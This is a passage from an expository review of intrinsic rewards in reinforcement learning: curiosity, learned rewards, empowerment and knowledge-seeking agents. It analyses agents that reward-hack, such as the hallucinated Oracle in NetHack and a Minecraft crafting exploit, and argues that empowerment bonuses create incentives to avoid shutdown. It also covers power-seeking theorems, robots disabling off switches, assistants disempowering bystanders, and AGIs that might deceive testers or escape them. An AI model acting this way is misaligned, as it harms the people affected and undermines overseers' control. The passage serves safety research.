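The Oracle task is different, because a hallucinated Oracle earns the full 50 under the task reward alone, exactly as much as the real one. An agent skilled enough to carry out the trick would have good reason to use it without any intrinsic reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, take this view. They describe the case as "a familiar kind of reward hacking", carried out by a much more competent agent. (They give its success rate as 40%,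 higher than the original figure.)

The agent trained on the task reward alone never reached the Oracle, real or hallucinated, so it never received any reward to learn from. Its failure shows that the task reward was not enough for this algorithm to discover the trick, but not what a capable agent would do with the same reward. D'Oro counts the agent's behaviour as aligned, though incompetent, but by that standard almost any reward would look safe if it was hard enough to earn.

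A better test would train an already skilled agent on the task reward alone. The agent could learn its skills from human demonstrations, or from Motif's reward, which the researchers would then remove. If it still learned to hallucinate the Oracle, combining the two rewards would not be necessary to produce that behavior. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

The team corrected the success check so that the agent had to stand next to the Oracle while not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than before. Combining the rewards therefore didn't prevent the agent from learning the intended task once the trick no longer earned a reward. This is the strongest evidence that the problem was in the check, although the team knew what to correct only because they had watched the agent play.

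The trick earned reward because of the faulty check, and the intrinsic reward affected whether the agent discovered it. The agent with the reworded prompt had the same check and learned the intended route, so a faulty check and a helpful intrinsic reward don't always lead to the trick. The name "misalignment by composition" describes a real problem for testing, because a designer who trained one agent on each reward and watched both would have found nothing wrong. But the name is misleading if it suggests that the task reward was sound. D'Oro suspects that chat models, which companies often train on several rewards at once, could fail in similar ways.

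Corrections that preserve the optimal policies would not have helped here, since hallucinating the Oracle was a perfectly good solution under the task reward.

### Similar cases and later experiments

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in Minecraft. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play by imitating videos of people, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted this as obtaining the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. This supports the view that a skilled agent and a faulty check are enough to cause this kind of failure.

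But more skill doesn't always make things worse. A version of the Minecraft agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of each game, when players make basic tools, did not fall into the trap. Agents that can craft properly have a reason to abandon the trick, because real tools let them make better items and earn more reward. The Oracle agent had no further reward to earn, because the episode ended as soon as it succeeded.

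It is unclear whether better language models make the trick easier to find. On the original Oracle task, rewards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led to much more consistent success than rewards from the 7- and 13-billion versions. But Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between them on the Oracle task or the score.

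Zheng and colleagues also built ONI, a system that collects the language model's judgements while the agent trains, so it doesn't need a dataset of earlier games. One version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. Agents trained on the task reward alone again failed on all the sparse tasks. The team kept the original Oracle task because it remains difficult, but noted that agents can solve it by reward hacking. Their main results include the agents' average performance on this task but not how they achieved it, so a high average could come from agents that reached the real Oracle or hallucinated it.

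## Reward functions and drives that are themselves learned

Klissarov and colleagues fitted Motif's reward to a language model's preferences before seeing how agents behaved with it. A designer can also train agents on many different reward functions and keep the function whose agents do best at the task. The designer then doesn't have to decide in advance whether the reward should include curiosity.

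### The optimal-reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced this approach. They developed it a year later, with Sorg, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (2010). The model is natural selection, which favours animals that leave offspring. Animals nevertheless find it rewarding to eat, play and explore, presumably because these activities helped their ancestors to reproduce. In the formal version, the designer looks for the reward function r* that solves

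r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole life of an agent that starts untrained and learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment. F is the designer's measure of success, such as the amount of food eaten. In the inner search, the agent looks for behaviour that earns a lot of r, and in the outer search, the designer looks for the r that leads such an agent to a high F.

The best reward can never do worse than F, because the designer could choose F itself as the reward. It can do better if the agent has some limitation that a different reward makes up for.

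In one of the experiments, for example, an agent lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the agent can't see it until they are on the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. F is the number of worms eaten.

The agent builds a model of the grid from experience and always takes the action with the highest value under that model. The model predicts what happens next from the current observation alone, which isn't enough, because the agent can only rule out locations for the worm by remembering where it has just been. The model therefore predicts food in places where the agent has eaten before.

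Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = a·(1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b·(1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0.5b for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.99b for one last taken a hundred steps ago. The table shows averages over 200 environments:

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
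|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent whose reward exactly matched the designer's goal ate about one worm in its life because it got stuck acting on its faulty model. The best reward function weighted neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and the agent that used it ate a worm about every 24 steps.

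Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have achieved this, because it would have preserved the policy that gets the agent stuck. The bonus helps because it changes which policy looks best, but the resulting reward suits one particular agent. If the designer later gave the agent a memory, a weight of 0.989 on neglected actions might only distract it.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and the search covered 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, so the agent practised and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

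Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to success directly and playing with boxes contributes indirectly, but a search can select a reward for either. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition distinguishes the two more sharply, by whether the reward depends on what the information means.

### Adjusting the reward while the agent learns

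Trying every candidate is practical for a reward with two or seven adjustable numbers, but not for a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. Their agent contains a policy with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. Training alternates between two steps:

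1. The agent plays, and the algorithm changes θ to θ′ so as to increase the usual combined reward, r_ext + β·r_int.
2. The algorithm works out how θ′ would have differed if η had been slightly different, and changes η so that the updated policy earns more task reward.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the second step is

(effect of η on task reward) = (effect of θ′ on task reward) × (effect of η on θ′)

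Suppose η is a single number, the intrinsic reward for turning left, and θ is the policy's tendency to turn left, which becomes θ′ after the policy update. If raising η by 1 would have raised θ′ by 0.001, and each unit of θ′ adds 30 points to the score, then raising η by 1 would have added 0.03 points. The algorithm therefore raises η. This step counts only the task reward, so it does not train the reward network to reward behavior that doesn't eventually help with the task.

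In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, agents with a learned reward outscored the same algorithm without one on all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% (on a scale based on human scores) in nine of them. But the comparison favours the new method, because they tried up to 24 combinations of settings per game for their agent and plotted the best, while the plain agent kept its default settings. They also chose games in which the plain agent already did well, so the result is weak evidence about hard exploration.

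A second set of experiments, with five simulated robots, is more convincing because the settings were the same for every robot. The agents received their task reward only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward helped four robots but hurt the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. When the team trained the policies on the learned reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The reward network had evidently learned much of the task, so the terms "task reward" and "bonus" no longer describe what each part contributes.

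Researchers can give such a network any screen and read off the reward, a number between −1 and 1, for each possible action. Zheng and colleagues recorded the rewards over 100,000 steps of play and plotted the average and spread for each action. The spread was large for most actions, so the network had not simply learned to favour certain buttons. The agent more often chose the actions with higher average rewards. But the plots don't show which features of the screen raise or lower the reward, and they describe only the final network, whereas the agent learned from many different reward functions as the network changed during training.

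### A reward for a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to many lifetimes. In the inner loop, a new agent starts with a random policy and trains for hundreds of episodes on the learned reward alone. In the outer loop, the algorithm adjusts the reward network so that agents collect more task reward over their lifetimes. Only the reward network passes from one agent to the next.

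The reward network takes the agent's entire history as input, so it can limit the reward for visiting a place to the first visit. Tracing the reward's effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the algorithm traces it through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate the task reward still to come.

The team tested this in four grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward did |
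|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays put for 200 episodes | Paid for visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then for returning to it |
| Random ABC | Objects A, B and C, worth −1 to 1, −0.5 to 0 and 0 to 0.5 | Paid for trying A and C once each, then for choosing the better one; penalised B |
| Key-Box | The same, but the objects are boxes that need a key | Paid for fetching the key, which is worth nothing in itself |
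| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Began to penalise the current best choice shortly before each swap |

Curiosity appeared, although nobody had programmed it into the reward, because information was useful in these worlds. Suppose the agent in Random ABC chooses one object per episode. Choosing C every time earns 0.25 on average. Trying A once earns 0 on average, so the agent gives up 0.25 in that episode. Afterwards it can always choose the better of the two, which earns about 0.40 on average, or about 0.15 more per episode than always choosing C. The agent makes up the loss within two episodes and keeps gaining for the rest of its lifetime.

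In Empty Rooms, the learned reward also beat a count bonus. Both the count bonus and ICM kept encouraging the agent to explore after it had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because every lifetime it was trained on had only one goal.

That makes the network harder to inspect than the one for Atari. Its reward for visiting A depends on everything that has happened so far, so an inspector has to test it on histories. In the non-stationary world, the network starts to penalise the highest-scoring choice shortly before the swap, but nothing in the first 200 episodes foreshadows this. Zheng and colleagues found the change by plotting the reward over time, and they could interpret it because they had built the world and knew when the swap would come.

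One clear advantage of storing knowledge in a reward was that the same reward network could train agents with reversed controls, agents with four extra moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Policies that had learned from many lifetimes performed badly with reversed controls. Under the original conditions, however, one of these policies, RL², did better than the agents with the learned reward. RL² is a network with a memory that trains directly on lifetime task reward and has no intrinsic reward.

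### Rewards from language models and automated search

Since then, language models have made it possible to search over rewards written as code. Eureka and Text2Reward were early examples. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for robot navigation in Python, test them and revise the better ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for both the reward and the program that decides what the agent observes. Such code can name each component of the reward, but if the search also chooses the observations, an inspector has to read both programs to work out what the agent is rewarded for.

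*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) applies the two loops to mathematics. A function scores how interesting each new mathematical object is given the theory so far, and a policy uses these scores to decide what to do next. The outer loop searches for the scoring function whose policy earns the most task reward in the long run.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns an extra reward for language models trained on human preferences. A penalty keeps this reward close to the potential-based form, and the paper reports that the largest resulting change in how policies rank is 0.001. This is a useful bound on how much the learned reward can change the objective, but it comes from the system's own developers.

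The most thorough recent test of a searched reward used only twelve numbers. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave an agent four artificial needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. It has a weight w, an amount by which the event relieves it, and a rate at which it grows back. The agent's intrinsic reward is the fall in total need:

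r_int = V(before) − V(after), where V = the sum of w·h²

For example, if a need has a weight of 1 and picking up a key reduces it from 0.5 to 0, the agent gets a reward of 0.25. If the need doesn't grow back, picking up another key gives no reward.

The search tried 240 sets of twelve numbers on two tasks. Half were chosen at random and half by CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. The best three CMA-ES candidates scored lower when Metoyer retested them with new random seeds, which suggests that their first scores were partly luck. The winning candidate rewarded the first pickup, drop and toggle of each episode, and only its drive for new views built up again after being met.

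On a third task not used in the search, this reward beat the task reward alone, a novelty bonus and the best randomly chosen candidate. But it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. An earlier reward, which Metoyer had hand-coded for the right key and door, solved it in all 20.

Metoyer then trained new agents on the winning reward in DoorKey, one of the two original tasks, and gave them a shortcut, an extra action that reset every need to zero. Resetting on the first step earned 0.64, the most intrinsic reward the formula allows per episode, so an agent could still earn more by also solving the task. But the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no intrinsic reward. As in the shaping experiments, the designer could not predict from the best policy what the agent would learn.

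The search could not have selected against this exploit, because no candidate had ever faced it. But Metoyer correctly predicted the collapse from the reward's twelve numbers before running the test. This was possible because Metoyer already had the reset action in mind, which someone else reading the same numbers might not think of.

### Whether a drive can outlast its bonus

All of these methods produce a reward function, but a trained policy may pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this distinction and uses the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the network for its behaviour, so its internal objective can differ from the reward as long as both lead to much the same behaviour during training. Zheng and colleagues built the inner loop themselves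 and could plot the reward that drove it, whereas a mesa-optimiser's objective would be somewhere in its weights, with no separate output to plot.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a related failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), without needing to show that the network was searching for anything. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. In another environment, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were made plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect ones they had no use for.

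The keys had never earned any reward, yet the agents pursued them beyond the point where they were useful. A curiosity bonus rewards exploration directly, so it's plausible that an agent would also keep exploring after it stopped being useful. But these agents were not trained with a curiosity bonus that was later removed, and no experiment appears to have tested directly whether novelty-seeking continues after its bonus is gone.

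The closest evidence reveals little about whether an agent keeps seeking novelty after its bonus is removed. When Forbes and colleagues phased out an RND bonus, the agent's score collapsed, but the score doesn't show whether the agent still sought out new rooms. Never Give Up played Robotank poorly with β = 0, but its network was still training on the bonus under other settings, so that result doesn't answer the question either.

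In theory, further training should remove the habit in some places but not in others. Suppose old bonuses have left an agent's estimate of a room's value 0.5 too high, and each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error. After 44 visits, the excess is below 0.01. If the agent discounts future reward, each detour on the way to a goal also reduces its return, so training discourages detours. But training does not discourage exploration that sacrifices no reward, as with the agents that jumped over skulls when no more points were available, or exploration in situations that arise only after training has ended.

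A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train one group of agents with a bonus and another without, remove the bonus, and keep training both groups on the task until they performed equally well. They would then place both groups in an unfamiliar maze with a television or an empty side room, and compare how long each group spent at the television or in the room. Varying the amount of training after the removal would show how fast any drive fades.

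Some designers deliberately keep curiosity in the finished system. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that uses it to collect training data and again to explore new environments at test time.

### Curiosity as an end and as a means

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI with brain-like learning algorithms. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), he argues that a learning algorithm may need a built-in curiosity drive to develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. He also considers the drive dangerous, because an AGI that values satisfying its curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about much more. In his deliberately extreme example, an AGI fascinated by the digits of π covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

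The best argument for such a drive is that a new agent can't tell how useful information will be. An agent that has never reached the distant door has no reason to think anything is behind it, so it can't search for the door as a means to a reward. Animals seem to start the same way. Singh and colleagues note that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort.

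The opposing view is that seeking information is just good planning. A chess program doesn't need a separate reward for keeping its queen, because it learns that losing the queen tends to lose the game. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for its task should investigate whatever might affect the task. RL² trained on task reward alone and did better than agents with a learned curiosity reward, which supports this view.

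But RL² learned to explore over a very large number of practice lifetimes, in small worlds where even an unskilled agent sometimes found a reward. Chess also gives a clear result at the end of every game. Neither example shows how an agent could start learning a task at which it almost never succeeds. They are better evidence that a capable agent can do without curiosity as an end in itself than that an agent can become capable without it.

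Byrnes largely agrees. He thinks designers can probably turn the drive off once an AGI is intelligent enough, and that this should eventually make it more capable because it will no longer waste effort on useless questions. So the disagreement is mainly about early training.

The worm experiment suggests a reason to be careful even later on. That agent was a planner, and it calculated that exploring would gain it nothing, because its model was wrong in a way it couldn't detect. A bonus for neglected actions made it explore anyway. A planner seeks information as a means to its goal only when it can detect that it might be missing something. How much a very capable agent would lose without the bonus depends on how well it can detect gaps in its own knowledge, and grid-world experiments can't settle that.

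An agent without curiosity as an end in itself would still gather information. Byrnes lists knowledge among the things that agents with almost any long-term goal will try to acquire, along with money, influence and protection from being shut down. But an agent trying to cure cancer has little use for the trillionth digit of π, while an agent that enjoys finding digits has no reason to stop. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal, while ICM continued to encourage it.

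Byrnes worries that designers may need trial and error to learn when to switch the drive off, and that the systems they test might by then be capable of deceiving them or escaping from the tests. His plan also assumes that switching off the reward switches off the motivation. If the policy has already acquired a drive of its own, designers would have to find it by testing the finished model and then train it away.

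## Empowerment, or rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

Curious agents learned to avoid dying in games because death returned them to familiar scenes. An agent rewarded for empowerment, meaning its control over its later observations, has staying alive built into its objective. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this reward in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005).

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single goal that would suit any animal or robot, without a designer having to adjust it to each task. Several familiar goals seemed to involve having more options. Othello players do better when they have more moves available, high-ranking chimpanzees have more choice of mates, and people with money can do more things. The researchers concluded that, other things being equal, an agent should keep its options open.

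### Counting options in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it by looking at its sensors afterwards. The message gets through if different sequences lead to observations that the agent can tell apart. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits it can carry:

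E(s) = max over p of I(a₁, …, aₙ; o)

Here s is the agent's current state, p is a probability distribution over action sequences, and o is the observation after the last action. I is the mutual information between the action sequence and that observation. Because E(s) is a maximum over p, it depends on what the agent could do from s, not on what it actually does.

If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can see its own position, and at each step can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is:

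| Where the agent is | Squares within one step | Empowerment | Squares within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In a narrow corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The corner and the corridor have equal empowerment over one step, but the corner has more over two, so the designer's choice of n affects which position the agent is rewarded for reaching.

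Randomness lowers empowerment. If one button reliably turns a lamp on and another turns it off, the agent has 1 bit of control over the lamp. If each button does the opposite 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits, and at 50% it has none. A television that can only be switched to a random channel gives the agent at most 1 bit, because the agent can choose whether to change the channel but not which one comes next. But a remote control with a separate button for each of 1,000 channels gives about 10 bits, more than the 5.93 bits that an agent in the open gets from five steps of walking, so an agent that seeks empowerment might keep hold of the remote indefinitely.

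Only influence that the agent can perceive counts toward its empowerment. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor readings, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a particular neuron fire. That ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result.

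Empowerment is also a poor substitute for curiosity. In their review of the field, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that empowerment ranks states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, but does not encourage the agent to learn this. They consider the two kinds of reward complementary.

### Learning empowerment from pixels

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to calculate channel capacity, goes through every action sequence and every state. A choice of five actions at each of five steps already gives 3,125 sequences, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

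Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions took the agent from state s to state s′. ICM's inverse model does the same for a single action. The decoder's guesses give a lower bound on the mutual information:

I ≥ H(a) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

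H(a) is the entropy of the agent's choice of sequence, and q is the probability the decoder gives to the sequence the agent used. Suppose the agent picks one of four sequences at random, so H(a) is 2 bits. If each sequence leads to a different place, a good decoder gives the correct sequence a probability of 1, and the bound is 2 + 0 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same place, the best the decoder can do is give each sequence a probability of ¼, and the bound is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A bad decoder can make the bound too low but never too high.

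Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the decoder learns from the agent's past experience. In the second, two other networks learn which sequences the decoder can recognise and how much empowerment each state offers. The agent chooses the action it expects to lead to the state with the most empowerment.

Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimates of empowerment in rooms small enough to calculate it exactly. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values rounded to 1.00. Empowerment was highest in the middle of a large room and, when there were two rooms, near the doors.

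They then ran agents with a horizon of five steps and no task reward. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and survived behind it. In a physics simulation, another agent learned to escape a predator that was following it. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. A designer might otherwise have written a separate reward for each behaviour. But Mohamed and Rezende illustrate these behaviours with maps and example paths, which don't show how reliably the agents did this. The agents also looked only one action ahead before measuring empowerment over five steps, so a trap that closed after ten steps would not have affected their choices.

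### Shutdown and confinement

A switched-off robot can't influence anything it observes, so its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues made the same point about an agent that a predator has eaten, since all of the agent's actions then have the same effect. In their review, Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and say that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". They also list being free instead of imprisoned among the preferences that empowerment is meant to capture.

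This affects the combined objective like a bonus that never fades. Suppose a robot receives a task reward of 10 for finishing its job, and its operator then switches it off. If the robot puts off finishing and stays in the open, it earns 3.70β per step, where β is the weight on two-step empowerment. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to 370β, so never finishing the job is the better policy once β exceeds about 0.027. At that weight, the robot would give up a task reward of about 4.6 to stay out of a locked cell of four squares, where its empowerment would be only 2 bits.

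An inspector can see this from the formula before training begins, but could not have seen from the formula that the other agents would jump over skulls. The robot's behavior still depends on what it has learned about being switched off. If shutdown never happened in training and its model doesn't cover it, the robot has no reason to expect zero empowerment afterwards. Mohamed and Rezende's agents avoided lava and predators, but the experiments did not include an off switch.

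Mohamed and Rezende mention that a designer could use empowerment as a potential for reward shaping rather than as an ordinary bonus. Within the limits of potential-based shaping, this would leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

### Why many other rewards favour options too

An agent may still have an incentive to avoid shutdown when empowerment is left out of its reward, because open options also help it reach other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

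Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so a robot that maximises its average reward over unlimited time stays on in the other four. With 100 states to settle in instead of two, shutdown is best in only one in every 101 assignments.

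The general theorems use the same kind of counting. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every function made by swapping its rewards between states. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many of these functions as the second. In their Pac-Man example, an arbitrary reward replaces the usual score. Dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most rewards make it optimal not to die straight away.

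Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, over a range of possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can move to either of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, and with three places the power is 3/4. They prefer this measure to empowerment, partly because it doesn't require an arbitrary horizon of n steps. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment keeps changing as n increases, depending on whether n is odd or even.

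An empowerment bonus creates a stronger incentive to keep options open than the one the theorems describe. An agent with an ordinary task reward will give up its options, or accept shutdown, whenever that earns the most reward, but an agent with an empowerment bonus loses reward each time it does so.

The obvious objection is that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than shuffling them, and a function that rewards a robot for shutting down on time remains available however many others there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to find functions that don't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking. The counting argument is useful because it shows that designers shouldn't expect a reward function to be safe by default, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find a safe one or how likely a carefully chosen one is to fail.

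The theorems also assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent's policy is optimal. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues point out that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Heading for the most powerful state is also not always optimal. In one small example with random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

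*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any decision-maker that designers can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, and predicts power-seeking to the extent that trained policies optimise the reward they were trained on. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

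### Maximising a person's options instead

Researchers have also proposed rewarding the robot for a person's empowerment. In 2017, Salge and Polani suggested empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. The idea is attractive because an injury, a locked door or a robot standing in the way all reduce what a person can do. A robot that protected the person's empowerment would have a reason to prevent all three, without needing a definition of harm or a list of the person's goals. Turner and colleagues report that game characters that minimise another player's empowerment behave like opponents, which gives the idea some support.

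Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a measure of a person's empowerment to the reward of a robot assisting them. Many assistive systems instead try to infer what the person wants, and they can fail if their model of the person is wrong. In the paper's illustration, the robot opens two doors so that the person can reach more places, whichever room they have in mind. Du and colleagues replaced full empowerment with an approximation that takes less computation. They tested the method with real users and believed they were the first to do so successfully. The method did not outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal.

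Because the robot's behaviour is part of the person's surroundings, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the person's empowerment for a given robot policy. A robot that reliably carries out any of eight commands can increase the person's empowerment by up to 3 bits, and one that ignores its off switch takes an option away from the person.

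But empowerment gives no special weight to the off switch. Suppose a person can reach 13 positions and can also decide whether the robot stays on. That makes 26 possible outcomes, or 4.70 bits. If the robot disabled the switch and opened a door that brought 30 positions within reach, the person would have 4.91 bits. The robot would get more reward for doing this, although the person might care far more about the switch than about the extra positions.

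### When helping one person costs another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to people the assistant is not trying to help. They placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant on a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. The assistant could move boxes, and earned reward either for the user's empowerment over three steps or for helping with the goal it inferred the user to have. (Their version of empowerment leaves out the maximum over ways of choosing actions.) After training, they measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

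| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost out in different ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

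Empowerment did better in the freezing results than the headline range of 27% to 96% suggests. Yang and colleagues think this is because an assistant that pursues an inferred goal treats the bystander as interference, whereas their empowerment calculation already assumes the bystander moves at random. If so, the low figure for freezing depends on how they modelled the bystander and may not carry over to other designs. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much, and the simulated people never adapted to the assistant.

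One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant designed to help only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person and know what actions each bystander can take.

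A simple sum can also favour people who already have many options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) discusses an alternative based on the term 2^(−ξI), where I is a person's power in bits and ξ is a positive constant. If ξ is 1 and the robot minimises the total of these terms, it prefers two people with 3 bits each (a total of 0.25) to two with 1 and 5 bits (about 0.53), although both pairs have 6 bits in total. The paper predicts that such a robot would usually divide resources equally, unless extra resources gave one person disproportionately more power. It also predicts that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate ones would make them less able to reach their goals. Both predictions are hypotheses without a formal analysis.

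## Agents that seek only knowledge, and the proposal for a "maximally curious" AI

Most of the agents described so far had a task, and their designers added curiosity or empowerment to help with it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible, without a teacher. In 2023, Elon Musk proposed something similar as a way to make very powerful AI safe for people. Orseau's agent exists only as mathematics, which makes it possible to prove things about it, and some of the proofs are relevant to Musk's proposal.

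### Working out which world it is in

Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI treats the world as a computer program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. It doesn't know which program it faces, so it considers all of them and gives shorter ones a higher probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the starting probability

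w(ν) ∝ 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε))

Here ν is a possible world, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and ε is a small positive constant. A world that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely. After every observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the programs that predicted it well and lower that of the others. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

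As *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes, a knowledge-seeking agent differs from this kind of agent only in its utility function. In place of reward, it maximises expected information gain. For a single observation, the gain is

IG = sum over ν of w(ν after) · log₂[w(ν after) / w(ν before)]

Suppose the agent considers only two worlds possible, one where a lever opens a door and one where the lever does nothing. If it thinks both are equally likely, it learns which world it is in by pulling the lever, and gains log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information. If it was already 90% sure that the door would open, the expected gain is only 0.47 bits. The agent therefore prefers the experiments whose results it is least sure of, and it plans several steps ahead to reach them.

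### Why random noise does not hold its attention

Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler rule, favouring observations it had thought improbable. In a deterministic world, this amounts to the same thing, because the agent can be unsure what it will see only if it doesn't know which program it faces. Every surprise therefore rules out some programs.

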